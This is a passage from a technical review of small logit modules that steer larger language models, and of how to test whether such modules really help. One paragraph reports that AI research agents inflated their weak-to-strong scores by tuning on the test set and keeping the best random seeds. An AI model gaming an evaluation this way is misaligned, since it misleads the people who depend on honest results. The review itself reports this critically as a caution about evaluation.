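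The theorem does not explain these results. If the experts had separate skills in the theorem's sense, the maths expert would match the base model on programming, but it raised the HumanEval+ score from 3.7 to 13.4. Both experts probably learned something in common, such as how to give a complete answer to a question. Adding the experts together applies this shared change twice. For example, if each expert raises a token's probability from 20% to 50%, the combination raises it to 80%. That may help when the base model is weak at the shared skill, and could account for some of the coding gain. The loss of nine points on GSM8K shows that the coding expert also changed something that affects mathematics, even though its own GSM8K score equals the base model's.

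The experts are as large as the base, so the test provides no evidence about small modules and large backbones. The formula is the same as the one for proxy-tuning the coding expert with the difference between the maths expert and the base. The combination requires running three 2-billion-parameter models. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one base model and did not make a strong comparison with weight merging, which would need only one model at run time.

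### Why larger combinations collapsed

When Kumar and colleagues added more experts, quality fell sharply. The combined model often wrote what looked like a complete program and then continued with gibberish. The researchers think the experts predicted different stopping points, so their combination kept giving too much probability to further text.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a program is finished, and the only likely next tokens are the end-of-text token and one continuation. The base model gives the end token 5%, the coding expert gives it 90%, and every other expert gives it 1%. The combination then stops 63% of the time with one other expert, 25% with two, and 6% with three. Experts that learned different end markers would have a similar problem, since each would lower the score of the other's marker.

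Rare tokens could also explain the gibberish. The formula multiplies the probabilities from $k$ experts and divides by the base's probability $k-1$ times. Suppose the base and every expert give a sensible token a probability of 90%, but the base gives an absurd token one in a million and each expert gives it one in ten thousand. After normalizing over these two tokens, the combined probability of the absurd token is about 1% with two experts, 53% with three and 99% with four. Kumar and colleagues did not test either explanation.

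The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If stopping is the problem, the developer could let only one model score the end token. If rare tokens are the problem, it should help to remove tokens to which the base model assigns low probability before adding the experts, as DExperts does. Anyone combining more than two modules should probably do both, and check how often answers reach the length limit.

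### UniR's tests with two modules

Kim and colleagues tested pairs of small modules on a frozen backbone. In one test, they gave the system German maths problems and asked it to reason and answer in English. They combined a module trained on English maths problems with one trained to translate German into English, using weights of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$.

GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each answer was correct and scored its language from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues call the second score translation quality, but they told the judge to rate only how well the response uses English instead of German. A fluent English answer to a misread question could therefore score 5.

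In general, more weight on the maths module improved accuracy, while more weight on the translation module tended to improve the English. In one problem, Billy has 60 potatoes and takes 90 seconds to peel each one and 5 seconds to chop it. With the maths module alone, the system correctly answered 95 minutes, but in German. With the translation module alone, it wrote in English about carrots and answered 6.5 minutes. With half the weight on each module, it answered 95 minutes in English.

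This is reasonable evidence that adjusting the weights can trade one behaviour against another, but weaker evidence that the modules' skills add up. The translation module alone also raised maths accuracy, and Kim and colleagues suggest this is because the backbone reasons better in English. But the backbone alone often stopped after translating the question, so anything that pushed it to continue might have helped. Replacing one of the modules with an untrained model would show how much of the effect comes from translation training.

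The other test used hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a research database. Kim and colleagues trained one half-billion-parameter module to predict whether a patient would return within 15 days, and another to sort the length of an intensive-care stay into one of four classes. They attached both to a 3-billion-parameter backbone, each with a weight of 1. They also tested the pair on predicting death, a task neither module was trained for.

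| Task | Measure | Backbone | Module for that task | Both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Accuracy | 39.5 | 52.9 | 44.9 |
| Readmission | F1 | 25.9 | 26.8 | 28.8 |
| Length of stay | Accuracy | 9.6 | 67.8 | 61.8 |
| Length of stay | F1 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 18.3 |
| Mortality | Accuracy | 39.8 | – | 63.7 |
| Mortality | F1 | 28.3 | – | 35.2 |

F1 combines the share of a system's predictions of a class that are right with the share of true cases of that class that it finds. Adding the second module lowered accuracy on both trained tasks but raised F1 by about two points. Kim and colleagues conclude that the modules contribute complementary knowledge.

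Comparison with a constant guess makes this doubtful. A system that put every patient in the same length-of-stay class and matched the module's 67.8% accuracy would have an F1 of 81 for that class and zero for the other three, an average of about 20. The single module's 16.3 and the pair's 18.3 are both lower, if those figures are also plain averages over the classes. The module may therefore have learned little more than to give the most common answer in a readable format. The pair's lower accuracy and higher F1 could mean only that its answers were more varied.

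On a yes-or-no question, always giving the more common answer is right at least half the time. The readmission module scored barely above 50%, and the pair scored below it. The pair scored 63.7% on mortality, but always predicting survival would beat that if fewer than 36% of the patients died. The mortality test also has no scores for either module alone, so the gain might come from one module or from answering in the right format.

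Giving both modules a weight of 1 doubles the total steering, which could also explain the loss of accuracy. Repeating the test with each module at half weight would help show whether the loss comes from excessive steering or from a conflict between the modules.

Kim and colleagues refer readers to an appendix of failure cases for conflicts between modules, but both cases are misread word problems. In one, the system overlooks that two children must share the remaining marshmallows. In the other, it takes a "3-piece place setting" to mean three of each item. Neither case involves two modules, so how often UniR modules conflict remains unmeasured.

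### Letting the weights change from token to token

A fixed weight applies a module at every token, even where the module doesn't help. If the weights could change at each token, the system could use the maths module for the calculation and the coding module for the program. This would in effect impose the separation that Kumar and colleagues' theorem assumes.

*Dynamic Logits Fusion* (2024) combines several small tuned models to steer a larger one. At each token, it chooses weights that move the large model about as far, in KL divergence, as tuning moved the small models. This needs no extra training. However, it controls only the size of the change, so it doesn't identify which of two conflicting small models is right.

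Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DLLG*, train a gate to set the weights. The gate is a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that takes the experts' internal states as input and gives each expert a weight between 0 and 1. The weights don't have to sum to 1. The next-token logits are the weighted sum of the experts' logits, with no separate backbone.

To train the gate, Li and colleagues had each expert answer about 24,000 maths and programming questions and checked the results. They then ran the experts on the reference solutions and trained the gate to output 1 for experts that had answered the question correctly and 0 for the others. The loss at each token is

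$$\sum_i (w_{t,i}-s_i)^2$$

where $w_{t,i}$ is the weight for expert $i$ at token $t$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the expert's own answer was correct.

The label is the same for every token in a solution, so the gate does not directly learn which expert is better at which token. The weight that minimises the loss is the probability that the expert would get the whole question right, given the text so far. This weight can still change as the text becomes more like mathematics or more like code. In an example from a programming benchmark, the maths expert had more weight early on and the coding expert had more once the program began.

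Li and colleagues tested DLLG with three experts of 1.5 billion parameters each, and separately with three of 0.5 billion each. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks for the larger experts and seven for the smaller ones. The last row is calculated from the scores they reported for the individual experts.

| Method | 1.5B experts | 0.5B experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best single expert overall | 41.0 | 31.4 |
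| Merging weights by task arithmetic | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| Equal weights on the experts' outputs | 46.6 | 32.8 |
| Best router (one expert per question) | 48.3 | 30.6 |
| DLLG | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| Best single expert for each benchmark | 49.8 | 35.0 |

DLLG beat equal weights by three points with the larger experts and by one point with the smaller ones. It beat the best router by 1.3 points with the larger experts. Li and colleagues ran several benchmarks on small subsets, including 128 questions from GSM8K, so a lead that small could be partly due to chance.

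The last row shows that a user who already knows the type of task would do about as well with one suitable expert, while running only one model. DLLG is more useful when questions arrive unsorted or mix several skills. On Code-R1, a programming benchmark, it scored 20.0 with the larger experts, compared with 15.3 for the best of those experts alone.

A simpler gate may be enough for much of this gain. Replacing the gate's language model with a small network gave an average of 48.2 with the larger experts, about halfway between equal weights and the full method. A similar gate could set the weights of small modules on a large frozen backbone, but Li and colleagues tested only experts of equal size. The gate would also need labels for every skill and would have to be retrained whenever a module was added.

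### Training one module for several objectives

A developer can train one module to handle every objective instead of balancing separate ones. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose this in *PARM* as an alternative to adding GenARM modules, each trained on preferences for one quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. They object that these modules are trained without regard to each other's effects and that running them all is slow.

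PARM is a single module that takes the user's weighting of the objectives as an input. A LoRA correction is normally the product of two thin matrices. PARM puts a small matrix between them and computes part of it from the requested weighting, while the rest is the same for every request. Each training step picks a random weighting, computes GenARM's preference loss for each objective, and minimises the weighted sum. A user who asks for 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness gets a module adjusted to that mixture, and the software adds its log-probabilities to the backbone's as usual.

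The weights can change an answer considerably. Lin and colleagues asked the system for advice on committing insurance fraud. It listed ways to do it when all the weight was on helpfulness, advised making accurate claims with valid documents when the weights were equal, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue that PARM can still mix up the features it learns for different objectives. Their module, *UniARM*, shares more parameters than PARM. It computes one set of features for all objectives, then scales and shifts them according to the requested weights. Its training also includes a loss based on which answer is better overall under those weights.

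Both groups report two measures. Hypervolume is the size of the region of score combinations that the system can match or beat by varying the weights. The mean inner product is the sum of the objectives' scores, each multiplied by its requested weight, averaged over requests. It is meant to measure how well the system follows the weights, but it also rises when every score rises. Xie and colleagues trained all three methods on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and used the modules to steer Alpaca models of 7 and 65 billion parameters for helpfulness and harmlessness.

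| Method | Hypervolume, 7B | Inner product, 7B | Hypervolume, 65B | Inner product, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate GenARM modules | 97.7 | 1.78 | 111.7 | 1.99 |
| PARM | 109.0 | 2.75 | 120.9 | 3.52 |
| UniARM | 129.2 | 3.58 | 131.8 | 3.76 |

Joint training did better at both sizes, though by how much depends on the set-up. Lin and colleagues had reported an inner product of 0.80 for GenARM on the 7-billion-parameter backbone, against 2.59 for PARM. They trained PARM for two passes over the data and the GenARM modules for one, which may have widened the gap. In another test, which used three objectives and trained each method for one pass, PARM still had the higher hypervolume, at 82.1 against GenARM's 44.4.

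UniARM's lead may also be somewhat overstated. Xie and colleagues describe using public reward models to label training pairs, and they also score the results with public reward models. A module trained on labels from the models that score it, or from similar ones, has an advantage over a module trained on other labels. Their ablations suggest that the shared features matter. On the smaller backbone, UniARM's hypervolume was 123.5 without the overall loss, still above PARM's, but it fell to 99.5 without the trained correction to the shared features.

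A single module also runs faster than several, but how much faster depends on the size of the backbone. Lin and colleagues claim that PARM is $k$ times faster with $k$ objectives. In their test with three objectives, PARM took 39.0 seconds to generate 512 tokens and GenARM took 48.4. The difference is only about a fifth of GenARM's time because the backbone has to run either way. With larger modules, Xie and colleagues measured 8.7 seconds for either PARM or UniARM and 18.6 for GenARM.

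The main drawback of joint training is that adding an objective requires retraining the module on data for all the objectives, whereas a separate module can come from a different developer at any time. Joint training therefore suits a fixed set of objectives whose balance varies from user to user.

### Interference in joint training

Training objectives together does not remove conflicts between them. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly. Its final accuracy was 53.5% when trained for accuracy alone, but 35.9% when trained for all three objectives with a fixed weight on each. Accuracy was similar in both cases early in training, then fell from its peak by 14 points with three objectives and by 6 with one, so most of the fall came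 from combining the objectives rather than from unstable training.

Lu and Jiang tried nine ways of balancing the objectives and found interference with most of them on two Qwen2.5 models, so the problem was not specific to fixed weights. On Qwen3-1.7B, however, most of the same methods improved all three objectives. They also saw interference in other tasks. When a model was trained to write summaries that were faithful, concise and covered the main points, its summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and coverage fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

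These experiments tuned whole models with reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about modules. A frozen backbone might limit the damage. But the summary measures for PARM and UniARM don't show whether each objective does as well as it would with its own module, and Lu and Jiang's results are a good reason to check.

Lu and Jiang also give a rule for predicting conflict. For a small training step on a combined score $S$, the average of reward $r_1$ changes by approximately

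$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,S)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the covariance is over answers the current model writes. If answers with a high combined score also tend to have a high $r_1$, then $r_1$ improves. When $S=r_1+r_2$, the covariance is the variance of $r_1$ plus the covariance of the two rewards.

The rule also applies to separate modules at small weights if their scores are accurate soft values for the backbone, because adding them then changes the backbone's distribution in the same way. Suppose half of a backbone's answers are long, and 60% of the long answers and 30% of the short ones are correct. The variance of correctness is 0.248, and its covariance with being short is −0.075. Adding a brevity module at the same weight as a correctness module would therefore remove 30% of the initial gain in correctness. At more than 3.3 times the weight, it would make the system less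 accurate than the backbone alone. A developer can estimate these figures before training any module by scoring a sample of the backbone's answers on both rewards.

The covariance rule holds only for small changes, so an objective with a positive covariance can still get worse later. In Lu and Jiang's maths and summarisation runs, accuracy and coverage fell even though the covariance was rarely negative. Their remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. On the maths problems, the highest target they tried raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, with some loss of conciseness. Training for accuracy alone reached 53.5%. COVER did not prevent the collapse in summary coverage.

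## How to test whether a small module has improved a larger model

A large model with a small module added can outscore the large model alone without gaining the skill the module's developers wanted to add. The higher score might come from a tidier answer format, longer answers or luck on a short test, and the module might have solved the same problems by itself. A fair test has to distinguish these cases. One of the main measures for doing so comes from research on weak-to-strong training, in which a small model supervises a larger one.

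### Training strong models on weak models' labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, with a small model standing in for the people. For each task, the experiment had four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and measured its accuracy.
2. The small model labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
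3. They fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the percentage of the accuracy gap between the small model and the ceiling that the larger model closes in step 3. It is 0% if the larger model only matches the small model, and 100% if it reaches the ceiling.

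The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The larger models almost always outperformed their supervisors, by margins that varied by task. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. For predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer, PGR was usually about 10%.

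Part of the shortfall arose because the larger models learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. They often agreed with their supervisors more than the supervisors were correct. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the larger model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it did not help in every setting.

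Their explanation is that the larger model already has much of the ability the task requires, so the labels only have to elicit it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves a version of this for one training algorithm, in which training brings out a feature the strong model learned in pretraining and preserves its abilities on other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues start from a similar hypothesis about logit differences, namely that reinforcement learning mostly activates reasoning abilities the model already has.

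Models trained on weak labels usually perform worse than models trained on correct ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to narrow this gap by using internal activations to learn which weak labels to trust. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR (performance gap recovered) of 23%, while nine Claude agents reached 97% in five days.

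The agents' best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding data. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they also used the test set for tuning. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. A high PGR on one pair of small models is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on much larger ones.

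### Small modules and unreliable supervision

"Weak" has two meanings in this literature. Burns and colleagues use it for unreliable supervision. They train the larger model without giving it the correct labels and test whether it can avoid learning its supervisor's mistakes. In most work on logit modules, "weak" just means small. The guides that Ouyang and colleagues use, like UniR's mathematics modules, learned from answers that a program had checked against known solutions.

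The small supervisors in the 2023 experiments had also learned from correct labels, but only so that they would make realistic mistakes when labelling new examples. People supervising a model on problems they cannot solve would have no correct labels to start from. A developer with checked answers could in principle train the large model on them directly. A successful module shows that the developer can save compute, but it is little evidence that people could supervise models whose answers they cannot check.

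Training a logit module with rewards from an unreliable judge could help show whether the combined model (the module plus the larger model) learns the task or the judge's mistakes. For example, a small model with systematic blind spots could grade the answers during training, while the developer keeps the correct answers for the final test. The most informative test questions would be those the judge grades wrongly, because a combined model that had learned the judge's mistakes would tend to get them wrong.

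### Recovery rate and PGR

Ouyang and colleagues report a different measure, the recovery rate, which starts from the untuned large model instead of the small one:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{combination}-\text{backbone}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{backbone}}\qquad \text{PGR}=\frac{\text{combination}-\text{guide}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{guide}}$$

Both measures use the large model's score after its own tuning as the ceiling. The two can differ widely, as in these invented scores.

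| Case | Backbone | Guide | Combination | Ceiling | Recovery rate | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination beats both models | 40 | 55 | 58 | 60 | 90% | 60% |
| Guide is better alone | 40 | 55 | 54 | 60 | 70% | −20% |
| Module has no effect | 57 | 55 | 57 | 60 | 0% | 40% |

In the second case, the guide alone would score higher than the guide and backbone together, even though the recovery rate is 70%. In the third, PGR is positive only because the backbone was already better than the guide. A developer needs both measures to rule out both problems.

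Both ratios become unstable when the gap they divide by is small. In the first case, if the combination's true score were anywhere from 56 to 60, the recovery rate would be between 80% and 100%, but PGR would be between 20% and 100%. Publishing the raw scores helps readers judge this instability and catch errors. On one benchmark, Ouyang and colleagues report scores of 21.0 for the backbone, 25.1 for the combination and 33.6 for the ceiling. Those scores give a recovery rate of 32.5%, but the reported rate is 84.1%, so either a score or the rate is wrong.

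The recovery rate also depends on which model is used as the ceiling. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested many reasoning models under the same conditions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3 before tuning. A version tuned with reinforcement learning, SimpleRL-Zoo, scored 76.9, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9. A combination that scored 76.9 would have a recovery rate of 100% with SimpleRL-Zoo as the ceiling, but only 68% with Qwen's instruction-tuned version.

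### Controls

Each control removes one alternative explanation for a gain.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The guide or module alone | The small model does as well without the backbone |
| An untrained module of the same size | The gain comes from sharpening or from combining any two models |
| A module trained on random rewards | Training helps without teaching the module which answers are right |
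| The tuned large model | The gain looks large only because there is no strong comparison |
| A better prompt and a flexible answer checker | The backbone already had the answers but presented them badly |
| An equal token budget | The gain comes from writing more |
| The same decoding settings | The gain comes from a better temperature |
| Several seeds | The gain is luck |

An untrained module is a control for methods that add the module's full log-probabilities, such as UniR. Other methods add the difference between a small model's logits before and after tuning. An untrained model would add nothing in that case, so a more useful control is a model of the same size tuned on an unrelated task or on random rewards.

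Answer format can account for large measured gains. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On a multiple-choice question about a runner's speed, the untuned model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the tuned one put the letter B in a LaTeX answer box. Both answers were right, but a checking program that read only the box gave the first no credit. On 500 questions from the same benchmark, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that program and 9.8 points with one that read answers in either form.

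Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, answer format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. Format made almost no difference on MATH-500 when the scoring program read only boxed answers, because both models already boxed theirs. It also made almost no difference for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe. All four tuned 7B models came from the SimpleRL releases, which also supplied the guides in RAST. A logit difference from such a guide could transfer the habit of boxing answers along with any reasoning skill. Rescoring saved answers with a more flexible program would detect this with very little extra work.

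A poor prompt can also lower the backbone's score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with the default prompt, and adding an instruction to use Python raised it by 15.0%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the untuned models than the models got in official or standardised tests. In several cases, the tuned model scored lower than the untuned model did when measured correctly.

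Comparing the backbone with and without the module at equal token budgets takes two tests. First, every system should have a limit high enough to finish its answers, because a low limit penalises whichever system writes more. Second, the backbone alone should attempt each question as many times as the combination's token budget allows, with a majority vote over its final answers. This would show whether the module helps more than using the extra tokens for repeated attempts.

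Decoding settings are harder to equalise. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and recommend finding the best setting for each model. A module can sharpen the output distribution, as lowering the temperature does, so a developer should compare the systems both at a shared setting and at each one's best setting. Ouyang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their untuned backbones, but sampled the combinations and tuned models 32 times. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, their 32-billion-parameter backbone answered one correctly, for a score of 3.3%. If it had answered three correctly, the best recovery rate on that benchmark would have been 47% rather than 62%.

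### Sampling error on a 30-question test

Each question on AIME24 is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a typical question of this kind, the standard error of its score from one run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{30}}=0.084$$

or 8.4 points. A 95% confidence interval is about 16 points either way, so a score of 30 is consistent with a true ability anywhere from 14 to 46.

Rerunning the test with other seeds removes only part of this error. Suppose the model never answers half of such questions correctly and has a 60% chance of answering each of the rest correctly. Averaging ten runs lowers the standard error from 8.4 to 5.8 points, but more runs can't bring it below 5.5 because the test still has only 30 questions. If the claim is only about those 30 questions, averaging ten runs lowers the error from 6.3 to 2.0 points.

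Real models vary by similar amounts. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the guide in ThinkLogit's main experiments, averaged 28.7 on AIME24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across ten seeds. Running the same model on different computing clusters also changed some scores by 6 to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can differ. Picking the best seed inflates the score further, since with a standard deviation of 4.8, the best of ten runs will score about 7 points above the average without any real improvement.

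Comparing two systems question by question is more precise than comparing their totals, because it cancels differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose the combination and the backbone each run once on AIME24, and the combination solves five problems that the backbone missed but misses two that the backbone solved. The gain is 10 points, but if the module had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time.

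Adding questions helps more than repeating runs. If the two systems differ on a fifth of the questions, a single run on 500 questions measures the gain to within about 4 points. Detecting a true gain of 3 points 80% of the time would take about 1,700 questions. A developer can reach that total by pooling several benchmarks, as long as they choose the benchmarks in advance.

### Why Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 are a risky pairing

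Much of the research on reasoning modules tests Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500. Training can raise these models' scores on that benchmark even when the rewards carry no information about the right answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards using GRPO, the algorithm that UniR also uses.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
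|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A chosen incorrect answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from incorrect or random rewards, and some got worse.

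Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward gains to GRPO's limit on how far each update can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 85% would reach the upper limit only at 102%, which is impossible, so the limit restricts only decreases in its probability. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its reasoning as Python code that it can't run. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others, and training on uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

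In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a different cause: Qwen saw the test problems during pretraining. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. Neither model reproduced any of the LiveMathBench problems released after the Qwen models. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, while random rewards gave no reliable gain.

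The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen has seen many of the problems. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that memorisation causes the random-reward gains, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways. For example, writing code without running it may do little to help with exact arithmetic. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that random-reward training could bring out existing ability in Llama-3.1-8B as well as Qwen2.5-7B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes such training as mainly changing the entropy of the model's predictions, which resembles the sharpening effect of adding a module. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate and treats the cause as an open question.

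A module could raise scores by pushing the backbone towards a remembered solution or towards writing code, and that gain might not carry over to new problems or other models. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and using uninformative rewards as a control. A UniR developer could run this control by training a second module with coin-flip rewards for the same number of steps. If the second module produces most of the same gain, rewarding correct answers contributed little to the first module's improvement.

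### A protocol

The following test should work for any module whose answers a program can check. It takes more compute than a single benchmark run, mainly because of the tuned large model and the control module.

1. **Fix the claim.** Before running the final test, write down the main comparison, the benchmarks and the smallest gain that would matter. Use at least two model families, and problems published after every model's training data ended or generated from scratch. For older problems, repeat the 60% completion check.
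2. **Tune on separate problems.** Choose the prompt and temperature for every system, and the guidance weight for the combination, with the same number of trials for each system. Do not return to this step after seeing the final scores.
3. **Run all the systems.** Test the backbone, the guide or module alone, the combination, the tuned large model, and the combination with an untrained or randomly rewarded module. Use the same hardware and software, a shared token limit that few answers reach, and at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. Add a majority vote by the backbone with the combination's token budget.
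4. **Save and rescore the answers.** Score them once with the benchmark's usual program and once with a program that accepts any clearly stated answer. Read a sample where the two disagree.
5. **Compare question by question.** Average each system's runs on each question, then take the differences. To get a confidence interval, resample the questions many times and recalculate the average difference. Report the raw scores along with the recovery rate and PGR. If the developer can afford it, repeat the training with another seed, since rerunning a single module cannot show how much modules vary.
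6. **Test questions that the guide cannot solve alone.** Run the guide 32 times on a large pool and keep the questions it never gets right. Then run every system on those questions with new seeds, including the guide, because a question it solves 5% of the time still has a 19% chance of producing 32 failures.

The last step shows whether the module does more than pass on the guide's answers. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reports that the strong model generalised correctly even to hard problems where the small one failed, and a logit module should meet the same standard. On questions that the guide fails, the combination should be compared with the backbone alone, which may already solve some of them. If the backbone solves 20% of these questions and the combination solves 30%, the module has helped the larger model use abilities that the guide lacks. If the combination gains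 only on questions that the guide can already solve, a system could use less compute by sending those questions to the guide and the rest to the backbone.

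## Moving reasoning skill from small models to larger ones

RAST, ThinkLogit and UniR have all raised the reasoning scores of backbones several times larger than the small models that guide them. How large the effect looks depends on the comparison. In its best test, RAST closes about 85% of the gap between an untuned 32-billion-parameter (32B) model and its tuned version, but beats the small guide alone by less than three points. Most of the gains shrink as the backbone gets larger relative to the guide.

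### Why a small model's changes might suit a large one

Ouyang and colleagues base RAST on the hypothesis that reinforcement learning leaves most next-token probabilities alone and changes only those of a few tokens that direct the reasoning, such as tokens that begin a check or a new approach. These changes affect how a model reasons rather than what it knows, so small and large models might learn nearly the same ones. The logit difference from training a small model could then be used in place of the one from training the large model.

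The RAST paper's first evidence is the test described earlier, in which an untuned model is given a tuned model's solutions and predicts each next token. Its top choice matched the tuned model's token 96.0% of the time at 7B, 95.6% at 14B and 95.2% at 32B. Adding RAST raised the 32B figure to 96.4%. In a 660-token solution, roughly the tuned model's average length on MATH-500, that would cut the mismatches from about 32 to 24.

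Similar rates at three sizes do not show that the same tokens change at each size. The high agreement may also be due more to the nature of mathematical text than to reinforcement learning, because any competent model can predict most tokens in a worked solution. A useful baseline would be how often two unrelated models agree on the same solutions.

Ouyang and colleagues also measured how much RAST changes the 32B model's distribution at each token. They report a KL divergence of 837.9 at words such as "check" and less than 1 at ordinary tokens. The contrast fits the hypothesis, but 837.9 is hard to believe. At a guidance weight of 1, the divergence cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest logit differences that RAST adds across the vocabulary, and a language model's logits usually differ by only tens.

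A more direct test used 50 solutions to compare the logit differences between tuned and untuned models at different sizes. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The recovery rate was higher when the small models' differences were more like the large models'. The hypothesis predicts this, but four model sizes give only six pairs of sizes, and models of similar size might work better together for other reasons.

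Cosine similarity is also a risky measure for logits because adding the same constant to every logit can change the similarity without changing the output probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and tuning adds 1 to the logit for "So" in one model and 1 to the logit for "Wait" in another. The similarity between these changes is 0. If tuning also adds 10 to every logit in both models, the probabilities stay the same but the similarity becomes 0.997. Subtracting the average from each model's logit changes before comparing them would remove this problem.

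### RAST on larger Qwen models

The guides in RAST's main tests are SimpleRL models, which other researchers made by applying reinforcement learning directly to untuned Qwen2.5 models. The table gives averages of the scores that Ouyang and colleagues report on six mathematics benchmarks. Each recovery rate is the average of the six benchmarks' separate rates, while PGR is calculated from the summed scores.

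| Guide | Backbone | Backbone alone | Guide alone | Combination | Tuned backbone | Recovery rate | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7B | 39.6 | – | 44.5 | 50.9 | 45% | – |
| 1.5B | 14B | 43.3 | – | 47.1 | 53.5 | 37% | – |
| 1.5B | 32B | 45.3 | – | 49.3 | 58.8 | 27% | – |
| 7B | 14B | 43.3 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 84% | 42% |
| 7B | 32B | 45.3 | 50.9 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 63% | 35% |
| 14B | 32B | 45.3 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 58.8 | 85% | 51% |

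The 27% average uses a corrected recovery rate for Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems, because the printed one is inconsistent, as noted in the previous section. With the printed rate, the average would be 36%.

PGR is less favorable than the recovery rate because the guides are already much better than the untuned backbones. A 7B guide scores 50.9 by itself, and adding it to a 32B backbone raises this by only 2.8 points. The 14B guide gains 2.7 points from the same backbone, and the 7B guide gains 1.1 from a 14B one. Still, the combination beat the guide alone on all six benchmarks in all three cases.

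PGR is also more reliable here because it compares only sampled scores, while the recovery rates also depend on the untuned backbones' greedy scores. An untuned model usually does worse when sampled at a temperature of 1, as in these tests, so a consistent comparison might well have given higher recovery rates.

With a given guide, recovery falls as the backbone grows, from 84% to 63% with the 7B guide and from 45% to 27% with the 1.5B guide. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that stronger backbones are generally more receptive to the signal, but that too wide a gap in ability can hinder transfer. Their averages support only the second claim. The 1.5B results may be too low because the prompt in those runs did not match the guide's training prompt, but this can't explain the drop with the 7B guide.

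Recovery was also lower on the hardest problems. With the 14B guide, the 32B backbone nearly matched the tuned model on MATH-500 (80.7 against 81.3) but scored much lower on AIME24 (18.3 against 27.6). Ouyang and colleagues suggest that small guides may not have learned the abstract reasoning and specialised methods that such problems need.

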